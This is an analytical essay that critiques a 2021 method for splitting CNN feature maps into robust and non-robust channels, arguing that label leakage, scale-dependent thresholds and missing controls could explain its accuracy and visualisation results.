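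Using a fixed reference and restoring the missing term would make the penalty an upper bound again, provided the noisy distribution came first. The penalty would still be lowest at the same noise level, because in that order the restored term is $(m_1 - m_2)^2$ divided by the variance of the reference, which doesn't depend on the noise. The noise level would stop affecting the preset only if the reference variance grew with the noise, as the true variance of a noisy channel does.

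### Where the fitted noise settles

The penalty pulls each channel's noise variance towards that channel's natural variance. Because the preset level $T$ is the largest of these natural variances, the penalty can't pull a channel's noise variance above $T$, so only the cross-entropy can push a channel into the robust part.

When the optimisation has fully settled, the slopes of the two terms cancel for every channel:

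$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L_{CE}]}{\partial \sigma_k^2} = -\beta\,\frac{\partial L_I}{\partial \sigma_k^2}$$

Above the natural variance, $L_I$ rises with the noise, so the right-hand side is negative. A channel can stay above $T$ only if slightly more noise in it would lower the expected cross-entropy, meaning that the noise helps the network predict the true label. A channel with no effect on the prediction can take noise without harm, but its noise settles exactly at its natural variance, so the algorithm puts it in the non-robust part.

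If the layers after the cut are linear, adding noise to a channel can't lower the expected loss. Linear layers turn the noise on the feature map into noise that moves the class scores up and down equally on average. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so this noise raises the loss more in the bad case than it lowers it in the good case. For example, with two classes and a correct class that leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If noise makes the lead 4 half of the time and 0 the other half, the losses are 0.02 and 0.69, and the average is 0.36. Every channel therefore settles at or below its natural variance, and the robust part is empty.

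Kim and colleagues do find robust channels, so either nonlinear layers after the cut make noise helpful, the optimisation stops before it converges, or the code differs from the algorithm in the paper.

Nonlinear layers provide a plausible mechanism. In the usual layout of VGG-16, the last convolution is followed by a rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, and then by max pooling, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring values. If those four values are equal and positive, and each receives independent noise too small to make it negative, the largest rises by about 1.03 standard deviations of the noise on average. The rectifier also raises the average of activations near zero, because it cuts off the downward half of the noise. For example, a value of exactly zero with noise of standard deviation 1 averages 0.40 after the rectifier. If a channel's activation raises the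 score of the correct class, adding noise before these steps raises that score further, and fitting therefore favours more noise.

A channel enters the robust part in this way because the noise adds evidence for the label used in the fit, which has no clear connection with how the channel behaves when someone attacks the image. Whether this mechanism operates also depends on exactly where the network is cut. In WideResNet-28-10, a rectifier, average pooling and a single linear layer normally come after the last convolution. Average pooling is linear, so the linear argument applies in full if the cut falls after the rectifier.

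This mechanism also seems unlikely to be able to fill a large robust part. With $\beta = 0.3$ and 100 channels whose noise variance is ten times their natural variance, the slopes cancel only if the cross-entropy falls by about 0.13 for every 1% rise in the noise variance of all 100 channels together. At that rate, a 10% rise would cut the cross-entropy by about 1.3. But it can't fall below zero, and it is already below 1.3 for any image whose correct class has a probability above 28%. The slope could be that steep at a single point, but this seems unlikely to happen routinely.

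An unfinished optimisation could leave many more channels above the threshold. Each $s_k$ starts at zero, so the formula in step 2 gives $\sigma_k = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, and every channel begins with a noise variance of about 0.48. All the channels start in the robust part if the largest natural variance is below 0.48, and none do if it is above. When natural variances are small, channels may therefore count as robust because the optimiser hasn't yet reduced their noise.

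Two hundred steps ought to be enough in most cases, though. When successive gradients are consistent, Adam changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. Reducing the noise variance from 0.48 to 0.05 means moving $s_k$ from 0 to about −1.4, which takes about 14 steps of 0.1. Progress could be much slower if the cross-entropy gradient varies a lot between random draws, since the algorithm uses only one draw per step. Even a settled fit will fluctuate a little. The channel with the largest natural variance is the most vulnerable to these fluctuations because its preset noise level is exactly $T$.

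The rest depends on the implementation. Lee, the second author of the 2021 paper, links to released code on a personal page, and the code could settle several points that affect the argument:

- **Sum or average.** The printed penalty is a sum over channels. If the code takes an average over VGG-16's 512 channels instead, the pull on each channel is 512 times weaker, and random variation in the cross-entropy gradient could easily overwhelm it.
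- **The missing term.** Suppose that the code keeps the printed order but gives the reference the channel's average activation as its mean. The penalty is then lowest at twice the natural variance. Any channel with more than half of the largest natural variance would tend to end up above $T$, even if the prediction didn't use it.
- **The variance calculation.** The algorithm takes one image as its input, which suggests that the natural variance comes from the positions within that image. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, that means four numbers per channel. A channel with the same activation at all four positions has a natural variance of zero, however strongly it responds, and the printed penalty is then infinite. The code must either avoid this case or handle it with some extra rule.
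- **The noise draw.** The printed loop draws new noise at every step. If the code reused a single draw, the fit could raise the noise wherever that particular draw happened to favour the true label, and the linear argument would no longer apply.

Kim and colleagues found that the number of robust channels falls as $\beta$ rises, which agrees with the idea that the penalty holds noise down. If the penalty compressed the map as it does in the work of Alemi and colleagues, a larger $\beta$ should mean more noise, and more channels should pass a threshold that does not depend on $\beta$. Kim and colleagues interpret the fall as robust units gradually moving to the non-robust side. A simpler explanation is that a larger $\beta$ pulls the noise more strongly towards the natural variances, none of which is above $T$.

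### One threshold for channels of different sizes

The threshold has a separate problem because the algorithm compares every channel's noise with the natural variance of the channel that varies most, but each channel's scale is arbitrary. In a network with rectifiers, doubling a channel's incoming weights and bias doubles its activations, and halving its outgoing weights then keeps the class scores the same for every image. The network's accuracy therefore doesn't change, and every adversarial example still works.

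Suppose a map has three channels with natural variances of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and the fit gives them noise variances of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30. The threshold is 0.20, so channels 2 and 3 are robust. Doubling the activations of channel 1 and halving its outgoing weights quadruples its natural variance to 0.80. Its best noise variance also quadruples, to 0.60, because the cross-entropy and the penalty depend only on the size of the noise relative to the signal. The other two channels keep the same values, but the threshold rises to 0.80.

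| Channel | Natural variance, before and after | Noise variance, before and after | Part before ($T = 0.20$) | Part after ($T = 0.80$) | Noise ÷ natural, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.15, 0.60 | Non-robust | Non-robust | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 | Robust | Non-robust | 5, 5 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.30 | Robust | Non-robust | 6, 6 |

The robust part has gone from two channels to none, although the network still computes the same function and is just as vulnerable to attack. The split therefore depends on more than the function the network computes.

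This matters even if nobody rescales the network. The algorithm recomputes the natural variances for each image, so a single channel can raise the threshold for all the others. If channel 1 responds strongly in one corner of a photograph and hardly at all elsewhere, its natural variance may be 0.80 for that photograph and 0.20 for the next. Channels 2 and 3 would then be non-robust for the first photograph and robust for the second, even if their activations and fitted noise were the same in both. In a 2-by-2 map, one large activation out of four is enough to cause this.

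A per-channel ratio would avoid the problem. Instead of comparing $\sigma_k^2$ with the largest natural variance in the map, one could compare it with the channel's own:

$$r_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_{z,k}^2}$$

Doubling a channel multiplies the numerator and the denominator by four, so the ratio stays the same. With a cutoff of 1, channels 2 and 3 are robust both before and after the rescaling, and a burst of activity in channel 1 doesn't change how the others are sorted. Channels whose natural variance is close to zero would need some care, because a small error in that variance would change the ratio a lot.

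The ratio would not stop the penalty from pulling each channel toward a ratio of exactly 1, where the penalty is lowest. If the layers after the cut were linear, every ratio would converge to 1 or below, and the robust part would still be empty. If they were nonlinear, a channel's ratio would converge to a value above 1 only if noise in that channel helped predict the true label. Measuring tolerance would also require a different penalty that keeps falling as noise increases, so that a channel's noise rises until it starts to harm the prediction.

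## How well does each part predict the label?

Kim and colleagues tested the masks by sending each part through the remaining layers by itself and counting how often the network predicted the correct label. This test doesn't depend on what the fitted noise measures. They ran it for both networks and all three datasets. They fitted the masks on clean images, attacked the network, and applied the same masks to the feature maps of the attacked images. The table shows accuracy in percent, first on clean images and then under PGD.

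| Network and dataset | Whole map | Robust part | Non-robust part |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 79.73, 44.71 | 99.87, 99.38 | 34.82, 20.64 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 90.35, 48.92 | 99.76, 97.91 | 57.09, 32.18 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 33.98, 16.13 | 83.11, 77.59 | 7.50, 4.69 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 82.56, 51.63 | 98.66, 96.61 | 44.67, 29.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10, SVHN | 93.53, 61.09 | 99.44, 96.33 | 70.43, 45.79 |
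| WideResNet-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 43.13, 18.84 | 96.35, 90.37 | 6.07, 2.83 |

The pattern was similar under FGSM and C&W. For example, C&W cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 40.32%, while the robust part scored 99.85% and the non-robust part 13.66%. Kim and colleagues think a successful split should produce this pattern, in which one part stays accurate under attack and the other loses accuracy as attacks get stronger.

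But the robust part predicts the label too well. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it is 20 percentage points more accurate than the VGG-16 network it came from. On Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 classifies fewer than half of the clean images correctly, while its robust part classifies 96.35% correctly.

### Why the robust part beats its own network

With all its channels, VGG-16 misclassifies 20.27% of clean CIFAR-10 images. With only the robust channels, the same remaining layers misclassify 0.13%, so the masks correct at least 99% of the network's errors. Deleting channels can't add information about the label. Removing distracting channels might help the network use its existing information a little better, but that is a poor explanation for a gain of 53 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Label leakage is a much simpler explanation. Each mask was fitted to its image's true label and has plenty of room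 to encode it. A VGG-16 mask has 512 on-off entries, while identifying one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits and one of 200 takes 7.6.

Schulz and colleagues saw a similar jump when they used the true label to fit the noise, but not when a separate network predicted the noise without it. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) studied the general problem for methods that select an input's most important features. They proved that features selected using the true label can predict that label better than the full set does. Features selected without the true label cannot do this on average, provided the predictions use the true probability of each label given the features.

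The leak occurs when the selection hides evidence for other classes. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge note reads "pt denies chest pain". If the selection leaves out "denies", the chance appears to be 80%. Jethani and colleagues also found leakage when they applied popular attribution methods to clinical data.

In the 2021 results, removing the non-robust part raises clean accuracy by 20 points, which is another reason for suspicion. Under the 2019 definitions, useful non-robust features help a network classify ordinary images, so a network without them should be less accurate on clean images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports that training that discouraged non-robust features lowered accuracy by 2% to 12% on five medical tasks. Either the part removed in the 2021 results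 is something other than a set of useful non-robust features, or the masks distort the measurement.

However, Kim and colleagues found that the non-robust part was more accurate than the robust part in networks with standard training, so leakage does not always favour the robust part.

### How a leaky mask can look robust

Leakage can also explain why the robust part still predicts the label under attack. Suppose a network has two classes, dog and cat, and four channels. The dog score is the sum of two channels, and the cat score is the sum of the other two. The table shows the activations for a photograph of a dog.

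| | Dog channels | Cat channels | Scores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5 | Dog 1.6, cat 1.1 | Dog |
| Attacked image | 0.4, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.9 | Dog 0.7, cat 1.9 | Cat |

High accuracy under attack doesn't show that the channels in a part are stable. A mask that keeps only the dog channels leaves the cat score at zero, so the network correctly predicts "dog" with and without the attack. But the attack more than halves the total activation of the dog channels, which change slightly more than the cat channels do.

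The same arithmetic limits the non-robust part. (This argument is original reasoning, not a published finding.) Take an image that the network gets wrong, and let $m$ be the score of the wrongly predicted class minus the score of the true class. If a single linear layer turns the channels into scores, and we ignore constants such as biases, the margins of the two parts add up:

$$m(Z) = m(Z_r) + m(Z_{nr})$$

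The network is wrong, so $m(Z)$ is positive. If the robust part predicts the true class, $m(Z_r)$ is negative, so the non-robust part must have a larger positive margin than the whole map, and its prediction is also wrong. For the attacked dog, the margins are 1.2 for the whole map, −0.7 for the dog channels and 1.9 for the cat channels. Rectifiers and pooling process each channel separately, so they do not change the argument, but several fully connected layers after the cut could.

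So when the robust part is right almost every time, the non-robust part fails on nearly every image the network gets wrong. An attack that makes the network fail more often lowers the highest accuracy the non-robust part can reach, whatever its channels are like. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 is right 44.71% of the time, so its non-robust part could not score much above 45%.

It would be more informative if the non-robust part lost a larger share of its accuracy than the network did, but under PGD the non-robust part keeps the larger share in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, for example, the VGG-16 network keeps 56% of its clean accuracy and the non-robust part keeps 59%. (If we first subtract the 10% that guessing would score, the figures become 50% for the network and 43% for the non-robust part, so the result depends on how one makes the comparison.) The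 C&W results support Kim and colleagues better on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust part of VGG-16 keeps 39% of its accuracy and the network keeps 51%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust part again keeps the larger share.

Real masks also separate the channels less cleanly than the one in the example. On clean SVHN images, the non-robust part of WideResNet-28-10 predicts the correct label 70% of the time, so many of its channels must support the true label rather than only wrong classes. Leakage tends to move such channels into the robust part, so without leakage a similar number of channels could probably do better than 70%.

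### A possible mechanism

Why would the fit assign more noise to channels that support the true label? One hypothesis starts from the rectifier effect described earlier, in which noise before a rectifier raises the average activation after it. For an activation $a$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, a + \sigma\epsilon)\big] = a\,\Phi(a/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(a/\sigma)$$

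where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the standard Gaussian and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The slope with respect to $\sigma$ is simply $\varphi(a/\sigma)$, which is always positive, so more noise always means a higher average. The effect is strongest near zero. The slope is 0.40 at $a = 0$, 0.24 when the activation equals one standard deviation of the noise, and 0.05 when it equals two.

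Raising a channel's average output helps the fit only if it lowers the cross-entropy. Suppose that one linear layer follows, with weight $w_{ck}$ from channel $k$ to class $c$, and that the network gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$. A small increase in the channel's output $h_k$ then changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial h_k} = \sum_c p_c\, w_{ck} - w_{yk}$$

This is negative if the channel supports the true class $y$ more than it supports, on average, the classes that the network currently predicts. Extra noise in such a channel acts as extra evidence for the true label, while extra noise in a channel that supports a wrong prediction raises the loss.

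The effect is also strongest when the network is confidently wrong, because the difference between the two terms can then be large and favours channels that would correct the error. When the network is already confident in the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1, so the two terms nearly cancel and give the fit little basis for treating channels differently.

The main weakness of the hypothesis is that, under the loss as printed, the effect looks too small to keep many channels above the threshold. It could still determine which side of the threshold each channel falls on if the code weights the penalty less heavily or the optimisation stops early. Comparing a trained network's masks with its last-layer weights would test this. If the hypothesis is right, the robust channels for a photograph of a dog should be mostly those with large weights to "dog". If not, the fit must be passing the label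 to the masks in some other way, because the accuracy figures are hard to explain without leakage.

### Controls that would settle the question

The 2021 paper contains none of the controls below, and no later study seems to have run them on its split.

The most direct control would fit each mask to a wrong label, such as "truck" for a photograph of a dog. If the method finds channels that withstand attack, the robust part should still predict "dog". If the mask encodes whichever label it was fitted to, the robust part will predict "truck". If the robust part predicted the wrong label anywhere near 99% of the time, its accuracy would be almost no evidence of robustness.

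Random masks of the same size would provide a baseline. The non-robust part of VGG-16 scores 34.82% on clean CIFAR-10 images, but a random selection of equally many channels might do no better. If so, the low accuracy would come from the missing channels rather than from a weakness in the remaining ones. Random masks would also show how well the later layers work with a partly empty feature map, which they never received in training.

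Jethani and colleagues suggest using the network's predicted label in place of the true one. This prevents the true label from leaking but leaves a subtler problem, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call encoding. A selection method encodes if its choice of features carries information about the label beyond the values of those features. Let $x_v$ be the values in a subset $v$, and let $E_v$ equal 1 when the method selects that subset. The method encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

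$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

For example, Puli and colleagues imagine a method that highlights a patient's height if the full medical record points to pneumonia, and hair colour if it points to a cold. Neither is a symptom, but anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient just from which one is highlighted. In practice, some methods that learn to explain the classification of handwritten digits select a single black background pixel whose position predicts the digit more than 90% of the time. *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022) likewise finds that tests based on deleting pixels depend strongly on the shape of the deleted region rather than the values of the deleted pixels.

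With predicted labels, the robust part of VGG-16 could therefore score about 80% on clean CIFAR-10 images by repeating the network's prediction. Because Kim and colleagues fit the masks before the attack, it could still score about 80% under attack, and so look immune even if its channels were vulnerable.

A single mask for the whole dataset would avoid this. One could average each channel's noise level over the training images, fix the mask, and test it on new images. As Puli and colleagues point out, a constant mask can't encode, because it selects the same channels for every image. If a fixed robust part kept most of its accuracy under attack and a fixed non-robust part didn't, that would be good evidence for a real difference between the channels.

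Using one mask per class is a compromise, but the label leaks again if the experimenter chooses the mask for each test image based on its true class. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) suggests a way to avoid this. It selects the important neurons for a single class and uses the reduced network only to tell that class from all others. Similarly, one could apply the "dog" mask to every test image and measure how well the dog score separates dogs from everything else.

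Kim and colleagues also attacked the whole network rather than the robust part. A stricter test would attack the network with the mask in place, so that the attacker looks for changes that harm the robust channels. This test also needs a fixed mask. In the dog and cat example, the mask set the cat score to zero, so no attack on the pixels could make that score win.

The closest published precedent for a control comes from pruning, which removes neurons while keeping a network's output the same. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) searched for irrelevant sets of neurons that still reproduced the original response, and found them. A similar search could look for masks that use only "non-robust" channels and still reach 99% accuracy. If such masks were common, high accuracy would not distinguish the robust channels from the others.

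Some later methods, including the one in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023), avoid the problem by finding the parts without test labels.

### Does the non-robust part predict the attacker's label?

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues fitted new masks on the attacked images. They kept only the images that the network misclassified under attack and measured how often the non-robust part predicted the same wrong label as the whole network. The table shows these percentages.

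| Network and dataset | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.78 | 93.43 | 93.72 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 94.90 | 96.21 | 95.75 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 63.39 | 65.84 | 55.68 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.35 | 95.06 | 94.42 |
| WideResNet-28-10, SVHN | 96.13 | 96.44 | 97.65 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 60.82 | 63.64 | 56.84 |

Kim and colleagues conclude from this close match that non-robust features are the primary cause of adversarial examples. On their account, the attack alters the brittle channels, which then shift the prediction to the wrong class.

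The match is real, but by the margin argument we would expect most of it even if no channels were brittle. The fit uses the true label, so it tends to put evidence for the true class in the robust part. If the robust part predicts the true class when the whole map predicts the attacker's label, the non-robust part has to score the attacker's label above the true one. The attacker's label then only has to outscore the other classes, which it usually will, because it already did so in the whole map.

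This explanation also fits the lower figures for Tiny-ImageNet. Besides the correct label, the attacker's label has 8 rivals on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 198 on Tiny-ImageNet, so many more labels could overtake it on Tiny-ImageNet when some channels are removed. But the lower figures don't rule out the causal account, since the brittle channels might be harder to isolate in a network that classifies so poorly.

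Many of these "attacked" labels may also have little to do with the attack. Under the paper's condition, an attack counts as successful if the network misclassifies the attacked image, even if it already misclassified the original. VGG-16 misclassifies 66.02% of Tiny-ImageNet images without any attack and 83.87% under PGD. If the attack rarely corrects an error, nearly four fifths of the images in that cell of the table were already misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the share is more than a third.

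One could distinguish the two accounts by fitting masks on clean images that the network gets wrong and checking how often the non-robust part predicts the same wrong label. If it does so about 94% of the time on CIFAR-10, as it does under attack, the result reflects how the fit divides the evidence in any misclassified image rather than what an attack does. Testing the causal claim would require measuring how far an attack moves each channel and whether undoing those movements restores the correct prediction.

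### A measure that needs no mask

Ilyas and colleagues had already measured how well non-robust features predict labels, without splitting a feature map. They trained a standard classifier, then chose a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly so that the classifier predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. A photograph of a dog might look unchanged to a person but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

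A new classifier that learned only from the visible content would learn nothing useful, because that content doesn't match the labels. If it does well on ordinary images, it must have learned from the small alterations. This test uses no mask that could leak a test label, and the test images are unaltered.

The team chose the targets either at random for each image or by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog image got the target "cat". The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

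| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets give lower accuracy but stronger evidence. With random targets, altering an image can shift a robust feature slightly toward the new label, and a classifier may learn from that faint signal. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated the size of this effect by training a linear model on ten features that were provably robust to small changes. With random targets, this model reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and a more flexible model might have done better. With fixed targets, the linear model scored 6.81%, below chance, because the robust features still point to the original class and the model learns the wrong rule from them. Ilyas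 and colleagues replied that this was one reason they built the fixed-target set. Accuracy of 43.7% on that set, despite the misleading robust features, is hard to explain unless non-robust features predict the label well.

They also found that the better a network architecture learned from the fixed-target images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original classifier fooled standard networks of that architecture. This suggests that different networks learn some of the same non-robust features.

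*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the experiment in 2026 on five medical datasets, using only random targets. The new classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, it reached 81.62%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the PathMNIST score may come from the leakage that Goh measured. The PneumoniaMNIST result may be more reliable, because with only two classes, a target that always differs from the original class is effectively fixed. However, the random choice could also have returned the original class. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all these classifiers to 0.04% or less, so whatever they learned was easy to attack.

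*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* accepts that non-robust features help supervised classifiers but questions whether they are useful in general. Besides supervised models, it tests models trained to match altered copies of the same image, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. After each kind of training, a linear classifier on top of the learned features measures how useful they are. On Tiny-ImageNet, the worst score, relative to training on the original images, was 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones, a wider gap than on CIFAR-10.

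These tests differ from the relabelling experiment in that their non-robust images come from feature matching, which alters an unrelated image until a standard classifier computes nearly the same features for it as for the original. Features from a supervised classifier can be expected to suit supervised learning best, so the study also extracted non-robust features from networks trained in the other three ways. Features from a network trained to match altered copies gave 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the new network learned the same way, but only 18.71% under supervised training. The study calls such features shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

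That is a good argument against treating non-robust features as general facts about what an image shows. It matters less when splitting a supervised classifier's features, because the split concerns what that classifier can use. The study's findings on robust features are more of a concern. A classifier trained in the standard way on "robust" CIFAR-10 images scored 81.79% on clean images but 12.37% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4 brightness levels. Features from a robust network can therefore still fail when someone attacks a classifier built on them, so the robust part from the 2021 method also needs to be tested by attacking a classifier built on it.

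Relabelling shows that useful non-robust features exist, but not that every attack exploits them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. Relabelling also does not identify which channels of a given network respond to useful non-robust features.

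Predicting the label from each part could help test a split. One could alter images of dogs so that the network predicts "cat", then apply one fixed mask, chosen without looking at the images' labels, to their representations. If the mask separates robust from non-robust channels, the robust part should still predict "dog" and the non-robust part should predict "cat".

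## What do the two parts look like when visualised?

We can't tell from accuracy figures whether part of a feature map responds to antlers, a green background or a pattern no person would notice. Kim and colleagues therefore turned both parts back into pictures. In their examples, the robust part looks like the true class, and the non-robust part looks like another recognisable class. They present this as a disagreement with Ilyas and colleagues, who called non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans".

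### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation searches for an image $x'$ that makes a chosen activation $a$ as large as possible:

$$x' = \arg\max_x \; a(x)$$

The search starts from random noise or a photograph. At each step, it computes how slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would change the activation, then adjusts all the pixels a little to raise it. The network's weights stay fixed. PGD works in much the same way, but it raises the loss instead and limits how far the image can change.

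This similarity to an attack causes trouble. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that an unrestricted search produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns, to which the network responds strongly. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. To get recognisable pictures, researchers add a regulariser, a rule that favours some images over others. There are three main families:

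- **Frequency penalties** discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, but they also suppress real edges.
- **Transformation robustness** means shifting, rotating and resizing the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.
- **Learned priors** are models of real images that keep the search close to realistic ones. They give the most photorealistic pictures, but it may be unclear which details came from the network and which from the prior.

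Kim and colleagues used frequency penalties and random transformations. Their paper defines the objective for a single unit but gives no formula for combining all the channels in a part.

A picture can also mislead by showing only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose picture suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several deliberately different pictures for it, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It even responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

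### t-SNE plots

Kim and colleagues also used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. For each point $x_i$, it turns the distances to all the other points into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\|x_j - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\!\left(-\|x_k - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. The algorithm then scores pairs of dots on the plane by closeness and moves the dots to make the KL divergence between the two sets of scores as small as it can.

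The plot will show round, well-separated clusters if the data contain them, but it can also show clear clusters that the data don't have. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. In the formula above, adding $C$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, so this factor cancels.

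For example, suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives distances of about 10.05 and 10.44, so points in different clusters are now only 4% further apart than points in the same cluster. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets are the same.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, showed that the relative sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot mean nothing, that the distances between them may mean nothing, and that pure noise can form dramatic clumps if the perplexity is low. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers to check how common misuse of these plots is, and note that practitioners frequently use them to study how clusters relate to each other despite these limits.

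Kim and colleagues plotted both parts for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. On clean images, the robust parts formed separate clusters for the ten classes, and the non-robust parts were partly disorganised. Under PGD, the robust parts stayed clustered and the non-robust parts became more jumbled. FGSM and C&W gave similar plots.

These plots add little to the accuracy figures, because label leakage could produce clusters here too. Each mask sets some channels to zero. If the masks for dog images tend to zero the same channels, the robust parts of those images will be close together whatever the remaining activations are. This can't be the whole explanation, because the non-robust parts have the reverse pattern of zeros and cluster less clearly. Running t-SNE on the masks alone would be a simple check. If the masks already cluster by class, the plots of the robust parts are weak evidence about the features.

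### The deer and the frog

In one of Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, the robust part of a deer photograph looks like a deer when visualised, and the non-robust part looks like a frog. After an attack, the network classifies the photograph as a frog, and the visualised whole feature map looks like a frog too. The robust part, fitted again on the attacked image, still gives a deer. Other examples include a house number 7 with a non-robust part that looks like a 1, a butterfly paired with a cauliflower, and a mushroom paired with a gazelle.

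Kim and colleagues conclude that people can recognise meaning in both parts, and that an attack strengthens the non-robust part until it dominates the whole map.

However, the deer's non-robust part already predicts "frog" on the clean photograph. The non-robust parts of the 7, the butterfly and the mushroom also predict the class that a later attack produces. This might mean that the split picks out the weakness that the attack exploits.

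It might also mean only that "frog" had the network's second-highest score. Suppose the whole map gives "deer" a score of 5, "frog" 4 and every other class less than 2. If a mask moves most of the evidence for "deer" into the robust part, "frog" will probably have the highest score in what remains. An attack meant to cause any wrong answer will usually produce "frog" too, because its score is closest to that of "deer". Both results could occur even if the evidence for "frog" isn't brittle. For example, it could come from a green background that no small change to the pixels would remove.

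One could distinguish between these explanations by targeting the attack at a class other than the network's second choice, such as "truck". If the non-robust part of the clean image predicts "frog" regardless of the target, it shows the network's second choice rather than the features that the attack exploits.

Kim and colleagues also mixed the two parts in different proportions:

$$Z_{\text{int}} = \lambda Z_r + (1 - \lambda) Z_{nr}$$

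As $\lambda$ fell from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.1, the pictures changed smoothly from the true class to the class that the attack produces, for example from a deer to a bird. The researchers take this as a sign that imperceptible noise in the image shifts the features towards the wrong class.

Mixing other features can also produce a smooth change, though. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) had already found that adversarially trained networks allow plausible interpolation between any two images. They mixed the two images' features and searched for an image that matched each mixture, and the results changed gradually from one image to the other. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture used by Kim and colleagues is the original feature map at half strength. An attack need not move the features along the line between the two parts,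 so the pictures don't show the path that an attack takes.

### Are non-robust features recognisable?

Ilyas and colleagues used feature matching to alter a photograph so that a standard network gave it nearly the same features as a second, unrelated photograph. The altered photograph still looked more like the original, but a classifier trained on such images, each given the label of its second photograph, did well on ordinary test images. So the standard network's features carried useful information about the second photograph that people could not see in the altered one.

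That claim is about small changes. Feature visualisation makes a pattern as strong as possible, with no limit on the size of the change, so a pattern could be invisible at the strength an attacker uses and still look like a frog when amplified. The two findings would then be compatible.

The type of network is a bigger difference. Kim and colleagues made their pictures from adversarially trained networks, whose features Engstrom and colleagues had already shown to look meaningful. Engstrom and colleagues searched, without a regulariser, for images that maximised single units in the layer before the final classifier of ResNet-50 networks. In the adversarially trained network, each unit consistently produced the same recognisable concept from different starting images. In the standard network, the results often looked meaningless or stayed close to the starting image.

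Engstrom and colleagues trained their networks against $L_2$ attacks and studied a slightly later layer, so their result may not apply exactly to the 2021 networks. But it suggests that almost any group of channels in those networks could produce something recognisable, including the channels labelled non-robust. If so, the pictures reflect the effects of adversarial training rather than the nature of non-robust features in general.

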